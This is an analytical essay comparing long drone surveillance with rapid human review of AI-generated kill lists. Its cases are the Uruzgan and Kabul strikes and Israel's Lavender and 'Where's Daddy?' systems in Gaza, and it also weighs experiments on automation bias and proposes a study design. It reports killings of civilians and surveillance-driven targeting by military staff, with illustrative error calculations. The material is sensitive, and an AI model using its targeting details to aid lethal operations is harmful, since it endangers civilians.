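Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication failures, and found no violation of the laws of war. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that two minutes before launch, people missed evidence of children at the site.

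In principle, anyone who noticed a child in those two minutes could have objected, as could an analyst who had seen Ahmadi fill the containers. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, and he did not single out one person who should have stopped the strike. Because the Pentagon classified his full report, much less is public about who doubted the identification than in the Uruzgan case. It is also hard to say whether any of the watchers recognized Ahmadi as a particular human being, because the inspector general was examining why they had misidentified him.

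### How more footage can strengthen a wrong guess

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret unclear evidence as support for it. The prayer in Uruzgan is an example. Devout civilians pray at dawn just as Taliban fighters do, so the prayer should hardly have changed anyone's opinion of the convoy, but the sensor operator treated it as proof. The chief screener, who was more careful about other things, also found it suspicious, because she had learned in training that fighters washed and prayed before an attack.

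Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose a crew starts out thinking that a convoy is as likely to be hostile as not. It then sees six things that civilians and fighters do equally often, and each time wrongly raises the odds that the convoy is hostile by half. By the sixth, the odds have risen from even to about 11 to one and the crew is more than 90 per cent sure, though nothing it saw was evidence either way. A crew that watched for five minutes might have seen only one of the six.

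Longer watching also gives people a chance to see evidence that separates civilians from fighters, such as a convoy driving away from the troops it is supposedly about to attack. But the Uruzgan crew explained this away too, by deciding that the vehicles might be going round the troops. One of McHale's officers asked the sergeant whether the travellers could have done anything to prevent the strike. He replied that they could have "travelled north", but they had no way of knowing that their lives depended on it.

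Bias was one of several causes. According to McHale, the Uruzgan crew said about 14 times that it wanted to use its weapons, and people who want to attack will be slow to accept evidence against attacking. Fear seems to have mattered more in Kabul. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Said also cited the heightened threat, and in Coffee or Die Magazine's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* he says that people who think a threat is imminent do not have "the luxury of time". The team had followed the car for eight hours and still felt rushed. Observation time is therefore a poor guide to how long anyone spent reconsidering the target.

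A military file on a 2018 strike in Somalia, reproduced in The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, suggests that methodical review without pressure to report quickly helps. Analysts changed their first assessment after going back over the same recording in this way. Said recommended new procedures against confirmation bias and better sharing of information during a strike, which would have helped the screeners in Florida more than another hour of video.

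### Strikes that watching delayed

The day before the Kabul strike, an American drone attacked a suspected Islamic State planner in Jalalabad. Geographical Imaginations quotes a report by Scott Ritter that the people monitoring the video waited until the man's wife and children had left the compound. If that is right, watching probably saved the family, but it does not show that the man was correctly identified.

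The Uruzgan record shows that the attack was at first postponed. At 5.14 the gunship's crew was ready to fire and asked for instructions. The captain in Khod thought the vehicles were too far away and wanted a positive identification, so he chose to keep watching. At 5.34 the gunship left without firing. The captain's decision to wait spared the travellers, more than 30 civilians, for three hours. He then ordered the attack based on what the Predator crew had told him during that time.

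Campo's interviewees described strikes they had prevented, but a strike that never happens leaves no wreckage for reporters to examine and seldom leads to an inquiry by a general. The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes are well documented because they killed civilians. They cannot show what long watching usually does, because the records of these two strikes would look the same whether such mistakes followed one long watch in five or one in 500.

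These cases also do not show that a shorter watch would be safer. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that a Predator crew joined a firefight in April 2011, soon found what it took to be enemy fighters, and killed two American servicemen. Senior Air Force officers told the newspaper that mistakes with drones were rare because drones could observe targets for so long. They may be right, but they were defending their own programme and did not compare long watches with short ones.

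The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports that during five months of one campaign in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets. This wider figure does not settle the question either, because some of those people may have been fighters and it does not show how long anyone had watched them. Said warned against drawing general conclusions from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. The misreading of ordinary behaviour in Uruzgan 11 years earlier gives that argument some support.

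Long observation does not guarantee identification or recognition. In Uruzgan, it did give people a chance at identification. The screeners saw children more than three hours before the attack, and the lawyer in Kandahar doubted the threat within half an hour of sitting down, but neither could speak directly to the captain. There is less evidence about recognition, though the Uruzgan crew watched people pray, cross a river and repair a truck without showing much interest in who they were.

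## Experiments on distance, time pressure and machine advice

Experimenters can change one condition at a time, which makes it easier to find causes than it is from interviews or strike records. Nobody can do this with a past strike such as the one in Uruzgan. However, no published experiment appears to have compared hours of watching with a quick review of a target list. Psychologists and political scientists have studied parts of the comparison, such as the effect of distance from a victim and how people respond when a machine contradicts them. Nobody died in any of these experiments, and many of the participants were students, cadets or members of the public.

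### Closeness to the victim

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many people obeyed up to the maximum of 450 volts, and varied how close they were to the victim:

| Position of the victim | Obeyed to the maximum |
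|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, protesting aloud | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| In the same room, with the participant touching him | 30% |

The first three figures come from Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*. The last comes from Miller (2014), in *Behaviour Change*, who reports that 70 per cent refused. Each condition had 40 participants, so hearing the victim's protests changed the result by one person, and being in the room with him changed it by another nine.

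The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb told Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram ran these conditions as separate experiments at different times and used only men. Something other than distance may therefore explain part of the fall in obedience. When Milgram moved the experiment to an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, obedience dropped to 47.5 per cent, although the victim was no closer.

Milgram's results give some support to Grossman's theory that distance makes killing easier, but they provide little evidence about long observation. A participant in the same room saw the victim suffer after each shock and could refuse to give the next one, whereas a drone crew sees what its missile has done only when it is too late to stop. Milgram's participants also had not watched the victim's daily life beforehand.

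In another of Milgram's conditions, which is closer to list review, participants did not have to give the shocks themselves, and 92.5 per cent went along with the procedure to the end. An officer who approves a target that somebody else will bomb is in a similar position, although he has more formal authority than Milgram's participants did.

Because experiments can't involve killing people, some researchers have used insects. Macmillan's *Does Killing Beget Killing?* describes an experiment in which participants believed they were grinding up bugs in a modified coffee grinder. Those who first killed five later killed more. Rutchick and colleagues (2017) found that people killed more insects when technology put distance between them and the insects. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, used the bug task because earlier research had left it unclear whether dehumanising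 a victim causes violence.

An officer who approves one name after another might become readier to approve the next, as participants in the coffee grinder experiment became readier to kill more bugs. But killing a bug is a very weak model of killing a person, and the experiment had no victim whom participants could recognize as human.

### A robot that disagrees at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two earlier experiments on machine advice about simulated drone strikes, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They tested 135 people from a university in a laboratory and then 423 people online.

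In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said that it could be wrong. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

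| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Firing decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed with a participant, it was right only if the participant was wrong. Online participants got about 65 per cent of their first answers right, so the robot should have been right in about 35 per cent of disagreements. Participants changed their answers in about two-thirds of these disagreements, and their final answers were less accurate than chance.

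People who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident if the robot agreed and eight or nine points less confident if it disagreed. Those who changed their answer after the robot disagreed had been less confident to begin with, at about 49 or 50 points compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept theirs despite its advice. After reversing their simulated decision about killing, they were still unsure, at 48 points in the laboratory and 54 online.

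The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Online participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9 per cent of cases and to a machine that displayed its answer in a text box in 65.1 per cent. This is relevant to list review, where the advice is usually text on a screen. Participants were also somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so they seem to have kept some reluctance to kill.

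Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone by then, so they could not check it. A trained analyst with a good file does have something to check, but an officer who spends a reported 20 seconds on a name may be more like Holbrook's participants, because he can hardly work out in that time whether the software is right.

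### Cadets and the public identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had finished its testing and training.

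Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they had the chance. Among those advised by AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. Some of the advice was correct, however, so a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias.

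The harder rounds increased switching by about three percentage points. That does not isolate the effect of time pressure, because these rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also report figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which apparently include rounds with correct advice in the total.

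Military training may explain the difference, but the study did not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

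Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. They recorded it in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. These figures are probably too high. The number of rounds is about what the design would produce if they had also counted those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, leaving no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that someone may also keep an answer out of confidence in it, without distrusting the machine.

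Ignoring a machine's advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Military personnel who distrusted the software

The experiments closest to list review so far are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a detailed replica of a real targeting system. The researchers wanted to learn whether officers defer to such software and found that they tended to do the opposite.

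*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says there was no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

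This is important evidence against assuming that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests. It comes from a large number of military personnel making the relevant kind of decision, whereas Holbrook and colleagues tested civilians on a memory puzzle. But comparing trust in two sources does not show that people check either one properly. If officers approved 90 per cent of an analyst's bad targets and 80 per cent of the software's, they would trust the software less but still approve far too many bad targets.

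The extra information could help an officer spot a mistake, but it could also make a mistaken recommendation look well supported. Participants who know that researchers are studying their decisions may also take more care than they would at the end of a long shift. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the paper also found that people with more vengeful attitudes towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, Arkin's concern about anger in war also applies to list review.

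Cadets in a command simulation, described in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), were similarly wary of a robot's moral advice. One wrote that the robot "is a computer program and does not know moral correctness". Others were willing to use it for intelligence but did not trust it to tell them what was right. This distinction may offer little protection, because targeting software normally presents a factual claim, such as that a man probably belongs to an armed group. An officer who would never take moral advice from a computer might still accept that claim, which makes up most of the case for killing the man.

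*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Australian researchers on labels that software overlays on video. Officer cadets acted as remote gunners protecting colleagues about 500 metres away. In short film clips, a person appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadets decided whether to shoot by clicking a mouse. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

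The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the picture was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they blurred it for another 27 cadets, but again found no significant effect. Small samples may be part of the reason. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, but even this gap was not statistically significant.

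The object a person carried made a much bigger difference than the label, and correct labels did not significantly help. In the clear version of those clips, with a wrong label on the screen, the cadets' estimated chance of deciding correctly was 94 per cent when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32 per cent when the person carried an oddly shaped camera. They would therefore usually have shot the person with the camera. Blurring the picture reduced the chance of a correct decision in the camera case to 20 per cent. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a tendency to hesitate before firing, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

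These cadets had a few seconds of video and a rule about hostile intent, so the experiment is a fair test of snap decisions about visible objects, such as whether someone is holding a camera or a rifle. It is a poor test of list review, because membership of an armed group usually isn't visible.

### Time, workload and an independent first judgement

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined time pressure more directly, in experiments with pathologists who used AI to help them interpret images. It reports that hurrying did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often. But their average performance fell further than time pressure alone seemed to explain, so the mistakes they made with AI may have become more serious. They were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first assessment, even when the suggestions were right.

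It is unclear how much of this would apply to a targeting officer. Pathologists train for years to read images and regularly learn that a diagnosis was wrong, whereas an officer may never find out whether the man whose name he approved was a fighter.

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of cases each reviewer must handle. To illustrate the possible change in scale, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Even a modest review of half an hour per name would take 25 hours for 50 names, which would require at least four people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per name, one person could finish in about 17 minutes. An army can therefore determine how carefully its officers review names by choosing how many reviewers to employ.

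The software's accuracy may also matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. In most of these experiments the advice was wrong about half the time. A real reviewer might see dozens of plausible names in a row before a wrong one, and by then may have stopped looking for errors. The low rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice could therefore underestimate how often real reviewers would follow it.

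One proposed remedy is to make people wait and think before they see the machine's answer. The evidence is encouraging but comes from a very different kind of decision. Holbrook and colleagues describe work by Buçinca and others, who reduced excessive trust in AI among people planning healthy meals. They used cognitive forcing functions, measures that push people to reason instead of relying on a quick impression. Examples include requiring a period of thought before the advice appears and showing it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying these measures in life-or-death decisions but did not test them.

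A delay probably helps only if the reviewer has useful evidence to examine. Unlimited time did little for Holbrook's participants because the image they were given no longer contained the answer. Reviewers with ten more minutes might likewise learn little from a name, a score and a photograph, but they could find a mistake if they had the recordings and messages used to produce the score.

A related remedy is to have the reviewer record an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation. Holbrook's participants did this in every round and still deferred to the machine most of the time. The pathologists and the West Point cadets were much less likely to change their judgements. The most likely reason is that they could see evidence for their own view, although they were also better trained. Neither Holbrook and colleagues nor Horowitz and Kahn included a group that saw the machine's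 advice first, so their experiments cannot show how much the first judgement helped.

A further difficulty with list review is that a name's presence on the list is itself a recommendation, even if the software's score is hidden. To get an independent judgement, an army would have to mix in files on people the software had not chosen and keep the reviewer from knowing which were which. That would add to the workload, and it would be safe only if approving one of these extra files could never lead to a strike.

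The benefit might also fade as reviewers get used to a system. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of experiments from 2023, people followed noticeably wrong AI advice and kept making the same kind of error after the advice stopped. An officer who has spent months approving a system's choices may have learned to make the same mistakes, so his first judgement may no longer be very independent.

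### An experiment to compare watching with list review

A direct experiment would have to vary how long participants watch a person separately from whether a human or a machine supplied that person's name. The best participants would be intelligence officers and drone crews who do this work. Researchers would spend several days filming actors from above as they played fictional people, and the participants would then review the footage.

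Half the participants would see one minute of video for each person, and half would see three hours, spread over several sessions. Within each half, the researchers would tell some participants that software had made the nominations and tell the others that a human analyst had. The files and the mistakes in them would be identical, so any difference between these groups would come from the supposed source. About one name in ten should be wrong, to make the nominations believable. The researchers could also add people whom nobody had nominated and ask participants to judge everyone before revealing who was on the list.

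Longer watching also gives people more evidence, and the experiment would have to separate this from recognition. For some of the wrong names, the clue to the mistake should appear in the first minute, so that everyone can see it. An extra group should spend as long reading an accurate written log of the three hours as the others spend watching. If the readers caught as many mistakes as the watchers, the pictures would add little to identification, though they might still affect whether people were willing to kill.

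The first measure would be how many wrong names participants caught. It would also have to account for the correct names they rejected, since someone who rejected everybody would otherwise get a perfect score. The second would be how often participants refused to strike someone they accepted was a correctly identified, lawful target. Such refusals are better evidence of recognition than caught mistakes, particularly if participants write down their reasons at once. A participant might refuse, for example, because the man has a daughter or because a wall might collapse on the neighbours.

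A week later, the researchers would ask participants what they remembered about each person. The fact that a man left home at seven would be useful for planning a strike, but participants who remember that he limped, or that he always stopped to talk to the same old woman, may have seen him as a particular person. Such memories would not prove this, since a hunter can also remember an animal's limp. Participants should not see the result of a strike before this test, because they would remember a body in the rubble however briefly they had watched the person.

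Suppose participants in the experiment catch half the wrong names with short watches, and each person reviews one wrong name. About 190 people would then be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 70 per cent with long watches, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Finding out whether a software label changes the effect of watching by 20 percentage points would take about 750. The Israeli experiments had more than twice that many participants, but did not require them to watch anyone for three hours.

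If long watches led people to catch more mistakes but not to refuse more often, that would suggest that time mainly helps with identification. More refusals and richer memories after long watches would support the claim that watching produces recognition early enough to affect a strike. If the effect appeared only when a human analyst had supplied the name, adding a drone watch after a machine nomination would be a weak safeguard, as in Airwars' story about Christo.

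The biggest limitation is that participants would know nobody was going to die. Deceiving them about this could do real harm. Milgram reported little lasting distress among his participants, but Macmillan notes that scholars who later searched his archives found less thorough debriefing and more distress than he had described. A safer addition would be to replay the hours before real strikes whose outcomes investigators have since established, and stop the recording before the missile. Participants would then be watching real people, although somebody else decided their fate years ago.

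## Accounts of list review in Gaza

Most of the public evidence about list review in a real war comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Six of them described Lavender for a report that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published in April 2024. All six had served in the war in Gaza and worked directly with AI that generated targets for assassination. The Israeli military disputes their account.

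### What the six officers described

Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, Fortune reported. Somebody had to decide how high a score made a person a target, so the figure of 37,000 depended on that choice. The officers told Abraham that the number changed as the army moved the threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

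At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the names it had listed by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. They no longer had to find out why the software had chosen someone, or look at the raw intelligence behind the choice. The officers said they had treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision".

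The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name did dozens of these checks a day. He felt that he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Another officer said the staff had at first looked for signs of machine error, but later checked only that the target was a man, which they could tell from his voice. The armed groups had no women, so the army assumed a woman's name on the list was a mistake. The Conversation quotes an officer who said it was "not feasible at all" for people to review every target.

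This testimony shows that some officers worked this way in the first weeks of the war and believed they were allowed to. The 20 seconds is one man's estimate of the time he usually spent on each low-ranking suspect, not an overall average.

Other reporters have since confirmed parts of the account. Sophia Goodfriend wrote in the London Review of Books that her own sources had confirmed the wide use of Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and a third system, Gospel, which is meant to identify where people on the list live or store weapons. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), New York Times reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found that, on the first day of the war, Israel had weakened its safeguards for civilians.

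In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce their documentary of the same name, a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers for it over three years, mostly intelligence officers, and these interviews are the largest body of later testimony. The testimony is not fully independent of Abraham's earlier reports, where some of it had already been published, and the 24 may include some or all of the original six.

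### The military's reply

In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied that any AI system tried to predict whether someone was a militant. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". IDF directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in the directives.

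The two sides may partly be describing the same software in different words, because a database that cross-references sources can also hold a score for each person. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF did not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, and asks whether a second round of vetting followed the machine's initial screening. This second disagreement is more important, because nobody can independently examine the case against a man in 20 seconds. Unless another officer did that work, many names were never independently examined.

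The six officers said that the army had relaxed its requirements, and the IDF replied by describing those requirements. A directive is also weak evidence of what officers did, especially in the first weeks of a war.

After the film's premiere in September 2026, an unnamed military official described the process in more detail in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). It has seven stages:

1. Analysts gather intelligence and compare the sources.
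2. A separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate the target.
3. Operational staff choose the weapon and the timing.
4. Military lawyers review the plan.
5. A commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Staff check further surveillance or intelligence just before the strike, and can cancel it.
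7. A separate unit reviews the result.

The official said that everyone in the film had worked in the first stage and could not know what happened later. For example, an analyst might remember a high estimate of civilian deaths without knowing that planners had then chosen a smaller bomb or that the neighbours had left.

That objection is reasonable for some of what the film reports about civilian deaths, but weaker for the testimony about list review, because people who worked where names entered the process are the right people to ask about how anyone checked them. The official did not say how long the second officer spent on each name. If that officer spent an hour with the raw intelligence, a hasty first check may have done little harm. But Abraham's source said he spent his 20 seconds before authorising a bombing, which sounds more like the second stage than the first.

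The military's statements about the interviewees are also hard to reconcile. On 11 September the IDF said it was impossible to verify whether they had served at all. Thirteen days later the official, who had not seen the whole film, placed all of them in the first stage. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) quotes a more careful statement from 1 October that the interviewees "usually" referred only to the early stages.

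*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Records of how long each officer had a file open before approving it, and of what share of Lavender's names officers rejected, would settle much of the argument, if the army kept them.

### What the quick check replaced

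An officer who spent 20 seconds checking a name was doing a different job from some Reaper crews that spent weeks watching one man. The officer was deciding whether the name belonged on the list, and a crew does most of its watching after that decision.

Before the war, Israeli analysts had to collect evidence that a man was a senior member of an armed wing, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. This was much more like preparing an American "baseball card" than watching someone by drone. The 20-second review should therefore be compared with the time an analyst used to spend on a file. No public source appears to give that time, though it was clearly far longer.

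Some recognition of targets as people may still have disappeared with the file work. An analyst who spends days on a man's calls and messages can learn that he is behind on his rent or worried about his mother. The researchers who interviewed drone crews did not interview the people who built these files, so it is unknown whether analysts took in such details or whether the details ever changed a decision.

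Israel probably had the evidence that a slower reviewer would have needed for many of the names. Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* reports that Israel's signals intelligence unit had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day since 2022. The unit reportedly used them to find bombing targets, but also to justify killings afterwards, when a recording played for the first time could no longer protect the person on it.

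The largest change, however, was in who could go on the list. The army had previously reserved this kind of assassination for senior operatives. A low-ranking fighter might have died in combat, but nobody would have prepared this kind of file on him or approved him by name for a bombing at home. For most people on the list, the quick check therefore did not replace file work either.

### What officers knew between approval and the strike

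"Where's Daddy?" sent alerts after officers had approved a name. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Balmer (2026) reports that the system behind the strikes drew on thousands of hacked mobile phones. Officers said in the film that an airstrike could follow as soon as a child's phone picked up the words "daddy's home".

This is a form of observation, but its only aim is to establish whether the man is in the house. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target turned out not to have been there. Officers had told Abraham in 2024 that there was sometimes a long gap between the alert and the bombing, during which the man could leave. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four of the digital tools the army used in Gaza to help decide whom or what to attack, and when, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

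The sixth stage in the official's account should have caught some of these mistakes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the air force sometimes redirected missiles in flight when civilians unexpectedly appeared near the target. If so, someone watched at least some strikes until the end and could still act on what they saw, as British Reaper crews could.

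But neither source gives the number of strikes that had such a check or the length of time anyone watched. A camera above a house at night cannot show who is asleep inside, so it might help protect a passer-by in the street but not the family of a man the army has chosen to bomb at home.

Some officers knew about the people inside because they were listening. One told Abraham and Szor that he had been aware, in real time, of hundreds of cases of families going about their normal lives. He mentioned a man talking to his wife, a television programme, prayer and a crying baby. He then gave clearance to bomb them. When asked why, he replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

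He could hear voices in the house, which a Reaper crew never hears, and by his own account he could still have affected the strike. The worry about list review is that nobody who can affect a strike observes the target closely any more, but in his cases he did. If he recognized the people he heard as particular people, the new system still allowed that recognition, but it did not restrain him. He may instead have heard the voices only as confirmation that the house was occupied, which was all his job required. His explanation suggests that the purpose of the bombing mattered more to him than anything he heard.

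This officer's clearance may only have confirmed that the intelligence was current, since according to the official, a commander approves strikes and intelligence analysts do not sit at the commander's table. Withholding that confirmation would still presumably have delayed the attack.

According to Screen Daily's review of the film, a second officer had listened to two young sisters' conversations to find out when their father, a suspected Hamas operative, would be at home. The strike that followed killed the girls and the rest of the family, and the officer then learned that the father had not been there. He had apparently followed the conversations closely but was still wrong about when the father would be home. Much like the drone operator who imagines being his target in order to hit him, he was paying close attention to people for a purpose unrelated to their welfare.

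### How the officers felt about the work

No published study appears to have measured distress or moral injury among people who review target lists. The evidence consists of accounts that a few dozen anonymous officers gave to journalists and descriptions of the film by people who watched it.

These descriptions differ on remorse. Screen Daily's reviewer thought that only a couple of the 24 sounded as if they had few or no regrets, and that the others seemed unable to process what they had done. Internazionale's *Perché Naza spaventa Israele* (2026), an Italian version of a Guardian editorial, says that they do not seem to have talked out of remorse and that some are proud of their work. The reviewer judged partly from silences and tone of voice, but the film-makers had digitally altered the voices to protect their sources.

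Abraham, who knows the sources, told Screen Daily that some were ashamed and felt they should not keep what they had done to themselves. He described others as more relaxed, with some pride in what they had learned from serving in a sensitive unit. He and Szor decided not to dwell on motives because they wanted to keep attention on the victims, so the film contains less about the officers' feelings than it could have.

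These feelings are also hard to connect with list review in particular, because the 24 had different jobs. One had designed Lavender's algorithm, according to Time Out, and another had a program that detected words such as "daddy" and "home". The officer who listened to the two sisters had spent time on one family and then learned how they died. That is closer to a drone operator's experience than to approving dozens of names a day, so any distress he feels is not evidence that a 20-second check distresses anyone.

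The first officer's sense that he added nothing is the only reaction clearly specific to list review, and it could protect him from guilt. The Guardian's editorial describes officers who told themselves that others were responsible. Renic and Schwarz would expect this in a system that divides killing into routine tasks, but American diarists who had watched their targets closely also told themselves that their superiors knew best.

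Some officers thought the software made the work more humane, or at least less vengeful. One said in the film that it was better to leave the monitoring and identification of targets to AI than to "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas". This is Arkin's argument for dispassionate machines. The concern was real, since Time Out reports that the interviewees spoke of their own initial rage and determination to take revenge.

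However, people rather than the software decided how many bystanders could die, according to both Kingsley and the official who spoke to i24NEWS. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with Hamas's attack still under way, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. He describes leaders who had been taken by surprise and feared another attack. The IDF denies that any fixed number ever made approval automatic. The official thought that an interviewee had confused such permission with a threshold above which a more senior commander had to sign off.

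The published accounts mention almost no refusals. Screen Daily reports that Abraham was selected for the Intelligence Corps and left on grounds of conscience after a week's training, but he never reviewed a list. The lack of published refusals is weak evidence that nobody refused, because an officer who asked for a transfer in the first week would have had less to tell a journalist, and the sources feared retaliation. The IDF says that soldiers who witness a violation of the law must report it, including the people in the film. No public count exists of such reports from the officers who reviewed names.

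### An illustrative calculation of time and errors

This calculation is illustrative. It assumes that each of the 37,000 people received exactly one check, which nobody has established. The longer checks in the table are hypothetical.

| Check for each name | Total time | What that would require |
|---|---|---|
| 20-second list review | 206 hours | 100 officers for about two hours |
| Half an hour with the file | 18,500 hours | 100 analysts for 23 eight-hour days |
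| Eight hours with the file | 296,000 hours | 100 analysts for 370 eight-hour days |
| Eight hours of drone video | 296,000 hours | 100 continuous video feeds for 123 days |

The first total is 37,000 times 20 seconds, or 740,000 seconds. The last row gives the usual comparison with a Reaper crew. It understates the work, because every feed needs an aircraft overhead and several shifts of people to watch it. The second and third rows give a fairer comparison because they concern the same job. Spending even half an hour on each file would take 90 times as long as the reported 20-second check.

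The number of wrong entries left after the check depends on how accurate the list was and what share of the errors the check caught. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 entries were correct, 3,700 were wrong, and a check that caught a share *c* of those would leave 3,700 × (1 − *c*) on the list.

Checking only the target's sex makes *c* small, because it catches a wrong entry only when the person is a woman. Lavender was designed to flag people who resembled known militants. Those militants were men, so most of the people it flagged wrongly were probably men too. A policeman or a fighter's male cousin would pass the check.

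| Check | Share of wrong entries caught (*c*) | Wrong entries left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,700 |
| Sex only, if 5% of wrong entries are women | 0.05 | 3,515 |
| Sex only, if 20% of wrong entries are women | 0.20 | 2,960 |
| File review that catches 60% of wrong entries | 0.60 | 1,480 |

In the 5 per cent case, 206 hours of human work would raise the list's accuracy from 90 per cent to about 90.5, so the officer who felt that he added nothing would have been nearly right. A file review would do better, but it would also remove some real militants by mistake, which the table does not show.

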